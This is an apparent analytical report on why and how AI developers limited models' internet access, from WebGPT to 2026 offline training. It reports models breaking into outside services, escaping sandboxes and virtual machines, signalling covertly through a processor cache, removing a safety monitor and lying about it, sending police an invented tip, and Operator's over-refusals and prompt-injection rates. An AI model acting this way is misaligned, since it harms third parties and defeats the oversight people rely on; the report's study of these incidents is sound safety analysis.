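In September 2026 Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reported that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, and that revenue per employee over twelve months reached $6.6m, up from $1.4m a year before. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and revenue per employee mostly reflects demand for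 the product. Still, the company now depends heavily on agents for its own engineering.

Anthropic owns the model, so it could run it inside an air-gapped network and still use it to write code. But its engineers would lose things such as online manuals, public code libraries, software from other suppliers and the ability to work from home. An OpenAI security engineer, writing anonymously on X and quoted by UNN, complained about people who ask why the company can't simply disconnect its models. He said that training runs need access to many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers constantly create and change the environments in which models run.

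Nobody has published an estimate of what isolation would cost an AI company, but the revenue lost to delayed growth gives a rough idea. Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales projected over a year) was about $81bn at the end of October 2026, up $10bn in a month, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. If isolation delayed Anthropic's growth by a month, the company would earn at the old rate for a month longer and lose roughly $800m. This estimate is crude because growth also depends on salespeople, prices and the supply of chips.

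EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the filing to mean that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. On that reading, a rule that slows the AI agents its engineers use threatens the company more than a rule that removes a feature from its chatbot.

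### Harm that falls on outsiders

A developer collects the revenue from a connected model, while most of the damage the model might do would fall on other people. Economists call such damage an externality, and factory smoke is the usual example. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, though Hugging Face was not a customer that had accepted this risk in return for a service.

Victims can sue, but they rarely recover everything. They first have to learn whose model caused the harm. An incident may cost a million people $50 each, which is too little for any of them to hire a lawyer. American courts often reject negligence claims by strangers who have lost only money, without injury or property damage. And a company can't pay out more than it owns, so in a large enough disaster the victims bear the rest of the loss.

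An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the decision to connect. Suppose that connecting its model adds $200m a quarter to a company's profit but brings a 5% chance each quarter of an incident that does $10bn of damage. The company would bear 10% of that damage through lawsuits, repairs and lost business. Its expected loss is 5% of $1bn, or $50m a quarter. That leaves an expected gain of $150m, so the company connects.

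The expected loss to everyone, including the company, is 5% of $10bn, or $500m. Counting only the damage and the company's $200m profit, the world is $300m worse off each quarter. The company would choose to stay offline only if it bore more than 40% of the damage, because its expected loss would then exceed its profit.

Experience would also mislead the company. If the chance of an incident is 5% each quarter, it has about a two-in-three chance of going two years without one. Its managers could then cite eight incident-free quarters as evidence that the danger had been exaggerated, even though the risk had not changed.

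A regulator could ban the connection and fine the company for breaking the ban. If the regulator detects half of all breaches, the company expects to pay half the fine, so the fine has to exceed $300m to outweigh the $150m net gain. If a rival connects and the company would lose another $150m of business by staying offline, connecting is worth $350m. Subtracting the same $50m expected loss leaves a net gain of $300m, so the fine has to exceed $600m.

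| Share of breaches detected | Fine needed if the rival stays offline | Fine needed if the rival connects |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $167m | $333m |
| 50% | $300m | $600m |
| 10% | $1.5bn | $3bn |

The top row resembles a commercial chatbot, which anyone can test, and the bottom row resembles a breach inside a company's own research network. In every row, the regulator needs a fine only half as large if the rule also keeps the rival offline.

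The example leaves out the benefit to customers beyond what they pay. If connected agents saved their users more than $300m a quarter on top of the price, connecting them would be good for the world and a ban would do harm. Opponents of a moratorium can reasonably make this argument, but it depends on the size and likelihood of the worst incidents, which nobody can estimate well. The model's developer has the best information on both, but also the strongest reason to underestimate them.

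Existing penalties look small beside these figures. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1m per violation, which would be negligible. The EU's limit for general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6bn, so a fine decided in 2026 would have been limited to about $138m. The limit will be at least $1bn in 2027, because the company had taken in $33.2bn by the end of September 2026.

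But Anthropic probably gains much more from connection than the $200m in the example, which is about 1% of its quarterly revenue. If it gained $1.7bn, the tenth of revenue considered earlier, and everything else stayed the same, the fine would have to exceed $3.3bn, roughly double 3% of its likely 2026 revenue.

### Lawsuits, insurers, customers and regulators

Several forces push companies towards caution even without a ban. In the example, they raise the company's share of the damage above 10%.

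Anthropic has told investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause and that it may be unable to buy enough insurance. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes its warning that a catastrophic incident might exceed the capacity of the entire insurance industry. Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»* cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300m for new AI risks, and that both it and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims. The invented company's share of the cost of its invented incident would be $1bn, more than three times OpenAI's cover.

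A shortage of insurance has mixed effects on how careful companies are. A company that must pay claims itself has more reason to be careful than one with a generous policy. But insurers often check their customers' precautions. A firm that wants cover against hacking usually has to show that it uses two-step logins and keeps backups, and an insurer could similarly require an AI company to run risky tests offline. Insurers that don't know how to price the risk can't offer a discount for reducing it.

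Customers can leave quickly. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and companies often use both its models and OpenAI's, shifting work between them. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that "the market will reward" trustworthy and secure AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. Customers would probably penalize a model that leaked their files, but it is less clear that they would penalize one that broke into somebody else's.

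Discouragingly, the figures from 2026 do not show customers or investors punishing OpenAI or Anthropic for harmful actions by their models, though both companies might have done even better without the incidents. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and its revenue rose by nearly half that quarter. The first risk listed in Anthropic's prospectus is that its models have taken harmful actions nobody directed. Within about two weeks of the prospectus's publication, investors had ordered enough shares to cover the entire offering, Rzeczpospolita reported, citing CNBC.

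Customers appear willing to switch AI models over price. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). A developer that sold only offline agents would give its customers another reason to switch.

Regulators have shown they can hurt a company much more than a fine would. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company withdrew both from sale, Fortune reported. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge* expects failures by autonomous agents to affect investors through legal liability and tighter regulation. Since nobody can predict when a government will step in or what it will object to, the threat of intervention encourages general caution more than any particular measure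 such as an air gap.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its managers some room to put safety before profit. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so outside shareholders could not easily force them to reconnect a model. But under Delaware law only stockholders with a sufficient stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so the owner of a hacked website cannot.

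Anthropic has warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the reputations of all of them and bring stricter rules, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Each company therefore benefits when its rivals are careful and bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow down, but by thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow down alone.

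## How AI products were connected to the web, 2021 to 2025

OpenAI gave a language model live internet access almost a year before it had a chatbot product. WebGPT, which it described in December 2021, was a version of its GPT-3 model that answered questions using a simple text browser. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected about 6,000 examples of people using the browser to answer questions and trained the model to imitate them. A second model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, then picked the best of several attempts. Evaluators preferred the selected answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

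WebGPT could search the web with Microsoft's Bing, follow links, scroll, and quote from pages, but it could not type into forms. The researchers had trained it to give answers with reliable-looking references, and they explained that a model able to fill in forms might edit a Wikipedia article to support its answer and then cite the article. Even if no human demonstrator had ever done this, the model might do it once by chance, and reinforcement learning would probably reward it and make the model do it more often.

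The researchers judged the risk from WebGPT itself to be very low, because it was far from capable of getting around these limits. They worried more about its successors. They wrote that as capabilities increase, "so should the burden of proof of safety" for giving models web access, "even at train time". They suggested tripwire tests to catch early any model that starts exploiting its surroundings. They did not specify what would count as proof or who would judge it. OpenAI did not take its training offline until the autumn of 2026.

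### ChatGPT gets a browser, loses it and gets it back

In February 2023, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, which used a model from OpenAI and searched the live web from its first day. Within days, users were publishing long conversations in which the chatbot had insulted or threatened them. Microsoft responded by capping the length of conversations but kept the chatbot connected to the web. It began raising the cap the following week.

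OpenAI connected ChatGPT to the web about six weeks after Bing Chat appeared. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), published on 23 March, announced add-ons for a small group of subscribers and developers from a waiting list. One was a browser that could send only GET requests, so it could read pages but not submit forms. OpenAI said it set this limit because transactions give more openings for security and safety problems, and it acknowledged that the limit reduced the risks without eliminating them. Another add-on, the code interpreter, let ChatGPT write and run programs on a computer with no internet connection, to prevent unintended effects on the outside world. OpenAI called this restriction "the right initial tradeoff".

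The limits did not cover the plugins that companies such as Expedia, Instacart and Zapier released that day. OpenAI suggested that people would use plugins to book flights or order food. It described these plugins as a "safety-first method" of connecting its models to the outside world, but its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send spam and carry out prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

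OpenAI opened browsing and plugins to everyone on ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month subscription, on 12 May, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). On 3 July it switched browsing off again because the tool might give users the full text of a web page if they asked for it. CMSWire quoted a help page where an OpenAI employee said the company wanted "to do right by content owners". The explanation did not cover harm the model might do to the sites it visited.

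Browsing returned to Plus subscribers on 27 September, after 86 days, and left its beta phase on 17 October. According to Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT Browse with Bing returns after being disabled 3 months ago*, OpenAI listed two changes: ChatGPT would now obey robots.txt, a file listing the pages a website's owner wants automated visitors to avoid, and it would identify itself to the sites it visited. But OpenAI had announced both features in March, so it's unclear what it had fixed. The features may not have worked properly before, or the repair may have been something else.

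The episode is still the clearest case in these years of a company taking web access away from paying customers. The company did it to satisfy publishers, who could identify the harm, since their articles were appearing in full, and could sue. The New York Times sued OpenAI that December over its use of the paper's articles.

### Claude operates a computer before it can search

Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, got web search in 2025, five months after developers could first have it operate a computer. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced the feature on 22 October 2024 as a public test for developers. Claude looked at screenshots, moved the cursor, clicked and typed.

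Anthropic kept Claude offline "for safety reasons" while it learned to use a computer, according to the company's *Developing a computer use model*. It trained Claude on a few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software. Offline training was enough for Claude to lead the field on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work. Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks, about twice the next-best score but far below the 70% to 75% that people usually manage.

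Once the product was on sale, Anthropic only advised developers to restrict its internet access. Its developer guide, *Computer use (beta)*, suggested running Claude on a separate virtual machine, allowing only approved sites, and having a person confirm important decisions. Developers could ignore this advice, so Anthropic had no ban to lift later. With American elections two weeks away, Anthropic itself monitored election-related requests and steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web addresses and using government websites.

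Anthropic gave safety reasons for releasing computer use so early. It said that its models did not yet need the stricter precautions it reserves for potentially catastrophic ones, and that it was better to face the problems of computer use now than to add the ability for the first time to a much more dangerous model. This argument is reasonable, but a developer could use it to justify connecting almost any model, because the next one will usually be more dangerous. The argument supports connecting early only if the company is willing to disconnect when it learns something bad.

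Web search followed on 20 March 2025, when Anthropic published *Claude can now search the web* (2025). At first only paying users in the United States could use it, with one model, and they had to switch it on. Anthropic gave no safety reason for these limits and promised to extend search to free users and other countries soon. Paying customers worldwide got it on 2 May, according to an Anthropic employee quoted by Willison (2025), and everyone else on 27 May.

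### Operator and Codex

OpenAI removed the read-only limit on 23 January 2025 with Operator, an agent with its own browser that could fill in forms and order groceries. Reiichiro Nakano, the first author of the WebGPT paper, was one of Operator's research leads. OpenAI restricted the agent to American subscribers on the $200-a-month Pro plan (*Introducing Operator*, 2025). Operator would hand control to the user for passwords and card numbers, ask for approval before sending an email or placing an order, and refuse banking transactions. On email and financial sites, it stopped if the user looked away from the page.

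OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that without these checks, the model made 13 harmful mistakes in 100 typical tasks. Five were hard to reverse or possibly severe, such as an email to the wrong person and a reminder to take medicine on the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that asking for approval cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. It also tested the model on 31 prompt injections that had worked on earlier versions. The model followed 62% of them with no protection and 23% with the finished safeguards. OpenAI reviewed the failures and considered only one truly concerning, which a separate monitoring program caught.

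The caution also led Operator to refuse requests that it should have accepted. It accepted only 55% of a set of such requests, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the ordinary chatbot model of the time.

OpenAI had promised wider access once it was confident in Operator's "safety and usability at scale". On 17 July it moved Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent and also offered it to subscribers on cheaper plans. The agent still asked for approval before purchases, so OpenAI had loosened the limits on who could use it much more than the limits on what it could do.

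By contrast, when OpenAI released Codex on 16 May 2025, the agent had no internet access while it worked (*Introducing Codex*, 2025). In its *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), published the same day, OpenAI considered four risks and relied on the lack of internet access to guard against three of them. A user could not direct Codex to attack a website, a mistaken command could not wipe a remote database, and a malicious web page could not reach the agent. If a hidden instruction got in through the customer's own files, the agent could not send stolen code out. OpenAI called the barrier "a critical layer of defense".

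Eighteen days later, on 3 June, OpenAI added internet access to Codex as an option, turned off by default. Programmers had been asking for it since the launch, according to Maginative's *OpenAI's Codex Gets a Major Upgrade*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it was for jobs such as installing and upgrading software packages and running tests that need outside resources. Sam Altman wrote that there were "complex tradeoffs" and that people should read about the risks carefully (Willison, 2025, *Codex agent internet access*).

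Some customers soon came to depend on Codex's internet access. In late June, about three weeks after OpenAI began offering the option, the setting disappeared from some accounts, and users complained in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Codex missing internet access controls*. One called the connection "the only reason I use Codex over other solutions". Another wrote that many of their workflows had broken.

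### How long each limit lasted

| Product and launch date | Limit at launch | Reason the company gave | When it loosened the limit | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT browsing, 23 March 2023 | Waiting list | To study real use and risks | 12 May 2023 (50 days) | Planned expansion; user requests |
| The same browser | Reading only, no forms | Forms carry more security risk | 23 January 2025, with Operator (22 months) | A model that could operate websites |
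| ChatGPT browsing, switched off 3 July 2023 | No browsing at all | Fairness to content owners | 27 September 2023 (86 days) | Changes to how it treats websites |
| ChatGPT code interpreter, 23 March 2023 | No internet for the programs it runs | Unintended effects on the outside world | Still largely in force in early 2026 | None |
| Claude computer use, 22 October 2024 | Developers only; steered away from social media and government sites | Prompt injection, misuse, elections | No set date | None stated |
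| Operator, 23 January 2025 | American Pro subscribers | To monitor real use closely | 17 July 2025, as ChatGPT agent (175 days) | Planned expansion |
| Claude web search, 20 March 2025 | Paying American users, one model | None | 27 May 2025 (68 days) | Planned expansion |
| Codex, 16 May 2025 | No internet during tasks | Misuse, mistakes, prompt injection | 3 June 2025, as an option (18 days) | Customer requests |

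Several of these limits were meant to be temporary. OpenAI and Anthropic often released a product to a few people before expanding access, and both usually promised the expansion on the first day. Limits on what a product could do are better evidence of how well restraint holds, and these lasted between 18 days and nearly three years.

### Whether rivals set the pace

Claude's web search fits this explanation best. Anthropic had earlier defended the lack of search by saying Claude was "designed to be self-contained", according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Business Ghana's *Anthropic adds web search to its Claude chatbot*, which attributed the change to competitive pressure. VentureBeat described search as one of the features users requested most and its absence as a critical gap between Claude and ChatGPT. Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude chatbot can now search the web too* said Anthropic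 was "playing catchup". ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok could all search already, and Willison (2025), in *Claude can now search the web*, called Claude's lack of search a big remaining reason to keep using other models every day.

Even here, nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the company had held search back as a precaution or hadn't built it yet, and "self-contained" could describe either. If it hadn't built search yet, competition sped up a feature but did not end a voluntary restraint.

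The explanation is weaker for computer use, since no other leading developer publicly offered such a product when Anthropic launched its own. Anthropic may have wanted to be first, which is also a competitive motive, but it wasn't responding to a rival's launch. OpenAI released Operator three months later, and Willison (2025) noted in *Introducing Operator* that its interface was very similar to Anthropic's demonstration. Three months is a short time to train and test a new kind of model, so OpenAI had probably started before it saw the demonstration, though Anthropic's launch could have affected Operator's release date or design.

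Bing Chat and ChatGPT were not ordinary rivals. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, Bing Chat ran on OpenAI's model, and ChatGPT's browser found pages through Bing. OpenAI had already shown in 2021 that it could build a browsing model. It said people had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT's launch, and that demand alone might have led it to connect ChatGPT to the web. In the summer of 2023, OpenAI kept ChatGPT's browser switched off for 12 weeks while Bing Chat went on searching, so competition did not always determine whether ChatGPT could browse.

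With Codex, customer pressure is difficult to separate from competitive pressure. Programmers wanted an agent that could install packages, and they could get one elsewhere, since Anthropic's Claude Code ran on their own computers with an ordinary internet connection. A complaint from a customer who can easily leave is more persuasive, whether or not the company has a particular rival in mind.

### Whether better safeguards opened the way

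The companies say they learned from early use, improved their protections and then widened access. Operator offers the best evidence, because OpenAI published numbers. But the fall from 62% to 23% on 31 attacks compares the same model with and without protections before its January launch, so it can't show that the protections improved between January and July, when OpenAI widened access. A lower score on the same attacks in July would have been good evidence, though a careful company would also add new attacks, since attackers don't only reuse old ones.

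OpenAI's exit condition for Operator also combined safety with usability. OpenAI alone decided when it had met that condition, and no outside body had to agree that 23% was low enough. The company published far more evidence about Operator than it had about WebGPT, so in that sense the burden of proof did rise. But it also had more to justify, because Operator could spend the user's money and WebGPT could only read pages.

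OpenAI kept its browser from submitting forms for 22 months, and when it released an agent that could, it added approval requests and supervision. The long restriction is weaker support for the companies' account than it first seems, because models were bad at using websites for most of that time. Claude's 14.9% was the leading score as late as October 2024. A company loses little by banning a model from clicking "buy" when the model would often click the wrong thing, and the ban ended soon after models became good enough for people to pay for the ability.

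Codex is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety improvements came first. Eighteen days is too short to make a model much more resistant to attack. OpenAI added controls for the customer and still warned of "elevated security and safety risks" in its documentation. Customers had to choose which sites to allow and check the agent's work log afterwards. The default stayed in place, as it did for GitHub's agent, but the customer now decided how much protection to keep. OpenAI took a similar approach in September 2026 with Dots, its always-on agents, letting users define what the agents could do without asking.

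OpenAI put almost the same restriction on the code interpreter as on Codex. When Simon Willison examined ChatGPT's code environment in 2026, nearly three years after the launch, it still blocked ordinary internet requests. The difference probably comes from what people use the two products for. Someone who uploads a spreadsheet and wants a chart rarely needs the charting code to be online, and ChatGPT can look things up with its separate search tool. But a programmer whose agent can't download a missing package may have to stop and do the job by hand.

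## OpenAI and Anthropic take their models offline in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic removed live internet access from much of their own research after models under test reached the internet and broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's. For most of the previous five years, the companies had limited what customers' agents could do online, but those agents kept gaining abilities while the companies restricted their own research.

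### OpenAI's pauses, July to October

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face published its own account (Fortune, 2026). In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use a tool that could reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restored a more limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time, letting some resume and changing others first. A coding agent that can't run code is nearly useless, so the company could hardly have kept the full stop in place for long, but it found live internet access easier to do without than code execution.

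On 7 August OpenAI slowed work on its unreleased model Astra. It said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety policy, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios first reported the news in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

By 18 August OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while staff used smaller runs to check the safeguards and gather evidence about how the models behaved. Engineers were rebuilding the network so that no single failure could put a model online. If a model broke out of its sandbox, or took over a service the sandbox relied on, a separate barrier was supposed to keep it off the internet and out of the company's other networks. Some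 Astra work met the new standard by then, but many jobs stayed paused until engineers could move them, starting with safety and alignment research.

The barrier failed a month later, on 20 September, when a research model exploited a configuration error, got online and reached another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. IANS dates the breach to 2 September, but OpenAI's statement, which ETV Bharat reproduced, gives 20 September. OpenAI stopped frontier training for the rest of the month and restarted it on 1 October.

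In the same statement, OpenAI said the model had found a way out of its "offline world", the company's name for its offline web. OpenAI had therefore taken this training offline before the September breach, and about a month or more before it announced the policy on 23 October. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, summarising TechCrunch, gives the impression that security tests pushed OpenAI into going offline. More probably, the tests led it to strengthen a restriction it already had. OpenAI meant to keep the model offline and failed, and commercial restraint would not have prevented that.

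### Testing the barrier

During the September pause, OpenAI assigned teams of agents running on its best hacking models to look for ways out of its research systems. After the Hugging Face incident, it had removed many connections but kept some to services for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard reported that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI said the agents could not easily use any of these weaknesses while hiding from its monitors. It patched the software, tightened the network rules and told the suppliers about the weaknesses.

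Developers usually run agents inside virtual machines, which are software imitations of separate computers, so that many agents can share one physical computer without touching each other's work. In another test, OpenAI told a group of agents to escape their virtual machines, and they combined several flaws to run code on the underlying computer, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l'AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti*.

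OpenAI also asked agents on separate virtual machines to exchange secrets without a network. They used the processor's cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. One agent pushed chosen items out of the cache, and another timed how long those items took to load again, reading fast and slow loads as a code the two had agreed on. OpenAI added a check for this to its monitoring. Disconnecting a cluster does not stop this, but messages sent this way reach only another program on the same computer.

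### How the offline web works

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, bars live internet access during frontier model training. Agents keep their browsers, code environments and tools for operating a computer, but these connect only to an offline web. According to TecnoAndroid, it contains a search index, copies of web pages and a message board, so agents can practise searching, using apps and working with other agents. Engadget reported that agents may communicate only with others that OpenAI has authorised.

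Someone still has to fill the store from the real web, and how they do it affects its safety. If the store immediately fetched any missing page an agent asked for, the agent could send information out in the address it requested, just as it could with an ordinary read-only connection. A store that takes in pages on a schedule the agent cannot influence is safer, but its pages will be out of date. OpenAI appears to have seen the danger. In training guidelines issued on 29 September, during the pause, it advised developers to attack every service a model could touch and gave the internet cache as an example, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

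OpenAI's policy requires that it can always prevent a frontier model from gaining "unauthorized, arbitrary access" to the live internet, as The Vanguard USA quotes it. This is narrower than a ban on all outside contact. A monitoring service with a single approved outside link could comply, provided the model could not use the link for anything else. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) used stricter wording, describing network barriers that "cut the entire cluster off from the internet". OpenAI may have removed some of the remaining links in the meantime, or it may have been describing the same arrangement more loosely.

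### What the restrictions cost OpenAI

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, though the share varies a lot between jobs. At that rate, OpenAI would spend roughly $20m on monitoring for every $100m of computing that agents use under this system.

The money pays for several layers of checking. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing and read the agent's actions and reasoning in full. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If the alert involves a serious security boundary, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI requires this for reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for any model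 at least as capable as one called Sol. Since 7 August, the requirement has also covered all use of Astra with tools.

The two-week pause in the summer and the 11-day pause in September also took up 25 days, about a third of the ten weeks between OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July and the restart on 1 October. That total overstates the lost time because smaller runs continued through the summer pause, but it leaves out the longer delay to OpenAI's largest run. The company also used a great deal of computing power to run the agents that attacked its systems, and has reserved more to continue those attacks.

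Keeping the models offline accounts for little of this cost. If OpenAI reconnected them tomorrow, it would still need the monitoring, the stronger sandboxes and the test attacks, and probably more of each, since a mistake could reach other people's computers at once. Reconnecting them would save the expense of maintaining the offline web and recover whatever training value the live web adds. The cut-off is therefore easier to keep than the total cost suggests. A company under financial pressure might cut monitoring first, because that would free computing power immediately.

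OpenAI wrote on 18 November that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that its new requirements slow model releases. It did not say how much of the delay was due to the offline rule.

### Anthropic widens its cut-off from hacking tests to all tests

OpenAI's July disclosure prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own records on 23 July. Anthropic found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents involving three models, the earliest from April. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing of Anthropic's Mythos 5, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

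In the spring, Anthropic had already set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, as part of a security drive for which it reassigned 150 product engineers. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company had cut off most outbound internet traffic. But Anthropic had largely overlooked tests during the drive, especially those run by outside firms. It later acknowledged that its only protection for these tests had been the configuration of the test environment.

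The company let its tests resume in stages. By 31 August, internal cybersecurity tests were running again with a classifier, a program that detects and blocks escape attempts. Outside testers could also resume if they followed new rules, including no internet access by default. Anthropic had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of it had restarted, but some training tasks were still awaiting human review or a better classifier.

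On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. Anthropic says it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many tests unrelated to hacking.

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a different kind of conduct found in the wider search. Claude had submitted real forms when it should not have, run commands on a university's server, and obtained data that public bodies charge for. On 18 July, during a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody acted on it. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal.

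Anthropic responded by extending its internet cut-off to all internal tests. The cut-off had previously covered only cybersecurity tests and some others that the company considered high-risk. Staff dropped some public benchmarks, moved others offline and restricted the tool that Claude uses to fetch web pages.

Anthropic adopted its broadest restriction in response to the October cases, which it considered much less severe than the earlier break-ins. One reason is that a company can identify a hacking test in advance but can't easily tell which ordinary web task will end with a message to the police. Politics may also have contributed, because some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies, and Anthropic had to brief the White House. IANS reported that the disclosures prompted a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems.

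### What stays connected

Anthropic's October rule covers tests, while OpenAI's main commitment concerns training. The two cut-offs are often reported as the same measure. TecnoAndroid, for example, describes OpenAI's offline training as the path Anthropic had taken earlier in October.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No live internet for frontier models | Not part of the October rule, though clusters block outgoing traffic by default |
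| Internal tests | No live internet for most | No live internet |
| Staff use | Connected, with monitoring of models that use tools | Connected, with automatic blocking in most agent use |
| Customers' use | Connected | Connected |
| Exit condition | Better safeguards "justify broader internet access" | Security and monitoring reliably catch this kind of behaviour |

The gap is most awkward when staff use the models. In one of the October cases, Mythos 5 got into a state agency's database without paying while an Anthropic researcher was using the model for work. A ban limited to tests would not have prevented that. OpenAI disclosed on 21 October that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had removed a safety monitor during internal coding work and then lied about it, The Vanguard USA reported. OpenAI's September training guidelines don't cover staff use or sale to customers either.

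Customers' agents have become more connected over the same months. OpenAI launched its Dots agents in late September, around the time it paused frontier training because a model had got online. Each Dot has its own cloud computer, can work around the clock and runs on GPT-6 Astra, from the model line whose development OpenAI had slowed in August. On 2 December the company extended Dots to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan and to more customers in Europe, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). It also made the agents less likely to ask again for permission a user had already given.

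Dots can use more than 10,000 apps and services, up from about 4,000 at launch, according to *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). Dots can also sign in to websites with a customer's saved passwords, and American subscribers can let them pay for things. OpenAI does not let frontier models in training read a live news page.

The companies defend this difference by arguing that a model on sale is safer than one in training. OpenAI points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so at that stage it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. Once a model is in use, OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls built into the product. Anthropic's hacking tests similarly use models without the classifiers that block malicious requests from customers. A finished model with its safeguards on should be less likely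 to attack anyone.

That argument is strong for the July break-ins but weaker for the October cases. Haiku 4.5, which sent the police tip, is an ordinary commercial model, and there is no obvious reason a classifier built to detect malicious code would stop a polite message typed into a public form. Anthropic noted that many of the October cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, and customers set unclear tasks every day. But a customer usually wants a particular result and may notice when the agent does something strange, whereas a test can run thousands of times with nobody reading the output.

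Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026) accused the leading laboratories of paying lip service to an industry-wide slowdown while they went on training and releasing models. Anthropic distinguishes a slowdown within one company from a slowdown across the industry. The first means choosing safety over speed when they conflict, which Anthropic says it has done. The second requires governments and rivals to act together, and Anthropic wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for that as soon as possible. The distinction is fair, but it also means that Anthropic's willingness to go further depends on what others do.

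### The objection that isolation costs too much

Before OpenAI published its policy, Steven Adler expressed doubts about whether a company acting alone should take on the overhead of isolation. He was referring to data centres with no internet connection at all.

OpenAI avoided most of this overhead by using software barriers, which let researchers work from their usual offices. These barriers are less secure than physical separation because someone can misconfigure them, as happened in September, and a model can exploit the mistake. The flaws in nearly every remaining service also suggest that physical separation would prevent more accidents than an outsider could have known when Adler spoke. It is still hard to say whether that would justify the overhead, because OpenAI closed the known holes and has not disclosed another escape from its training clusters since.

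In September, an anonymous OpenAI engineer complained about commenters who wanted the models disconnected. He was partly right, since researchers can open a connection by accident whenever they change a training environment, and OpenAI had to rebuild its barrier twice to get it to its present state. But his company was already doing roughly what the commenters wanted, or was about to, so the difficulty he described was more about time and money than about whether it could be done.

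Adler's point about acting alone has lost some force since Anthropic and OpenAI announced their cut-offs within two weeks of each other. They are each other's closest competitors for business customers, and each now knows the other has accepted some of the same burden, though neither has promised the other to continue.

### The objection that models learn less

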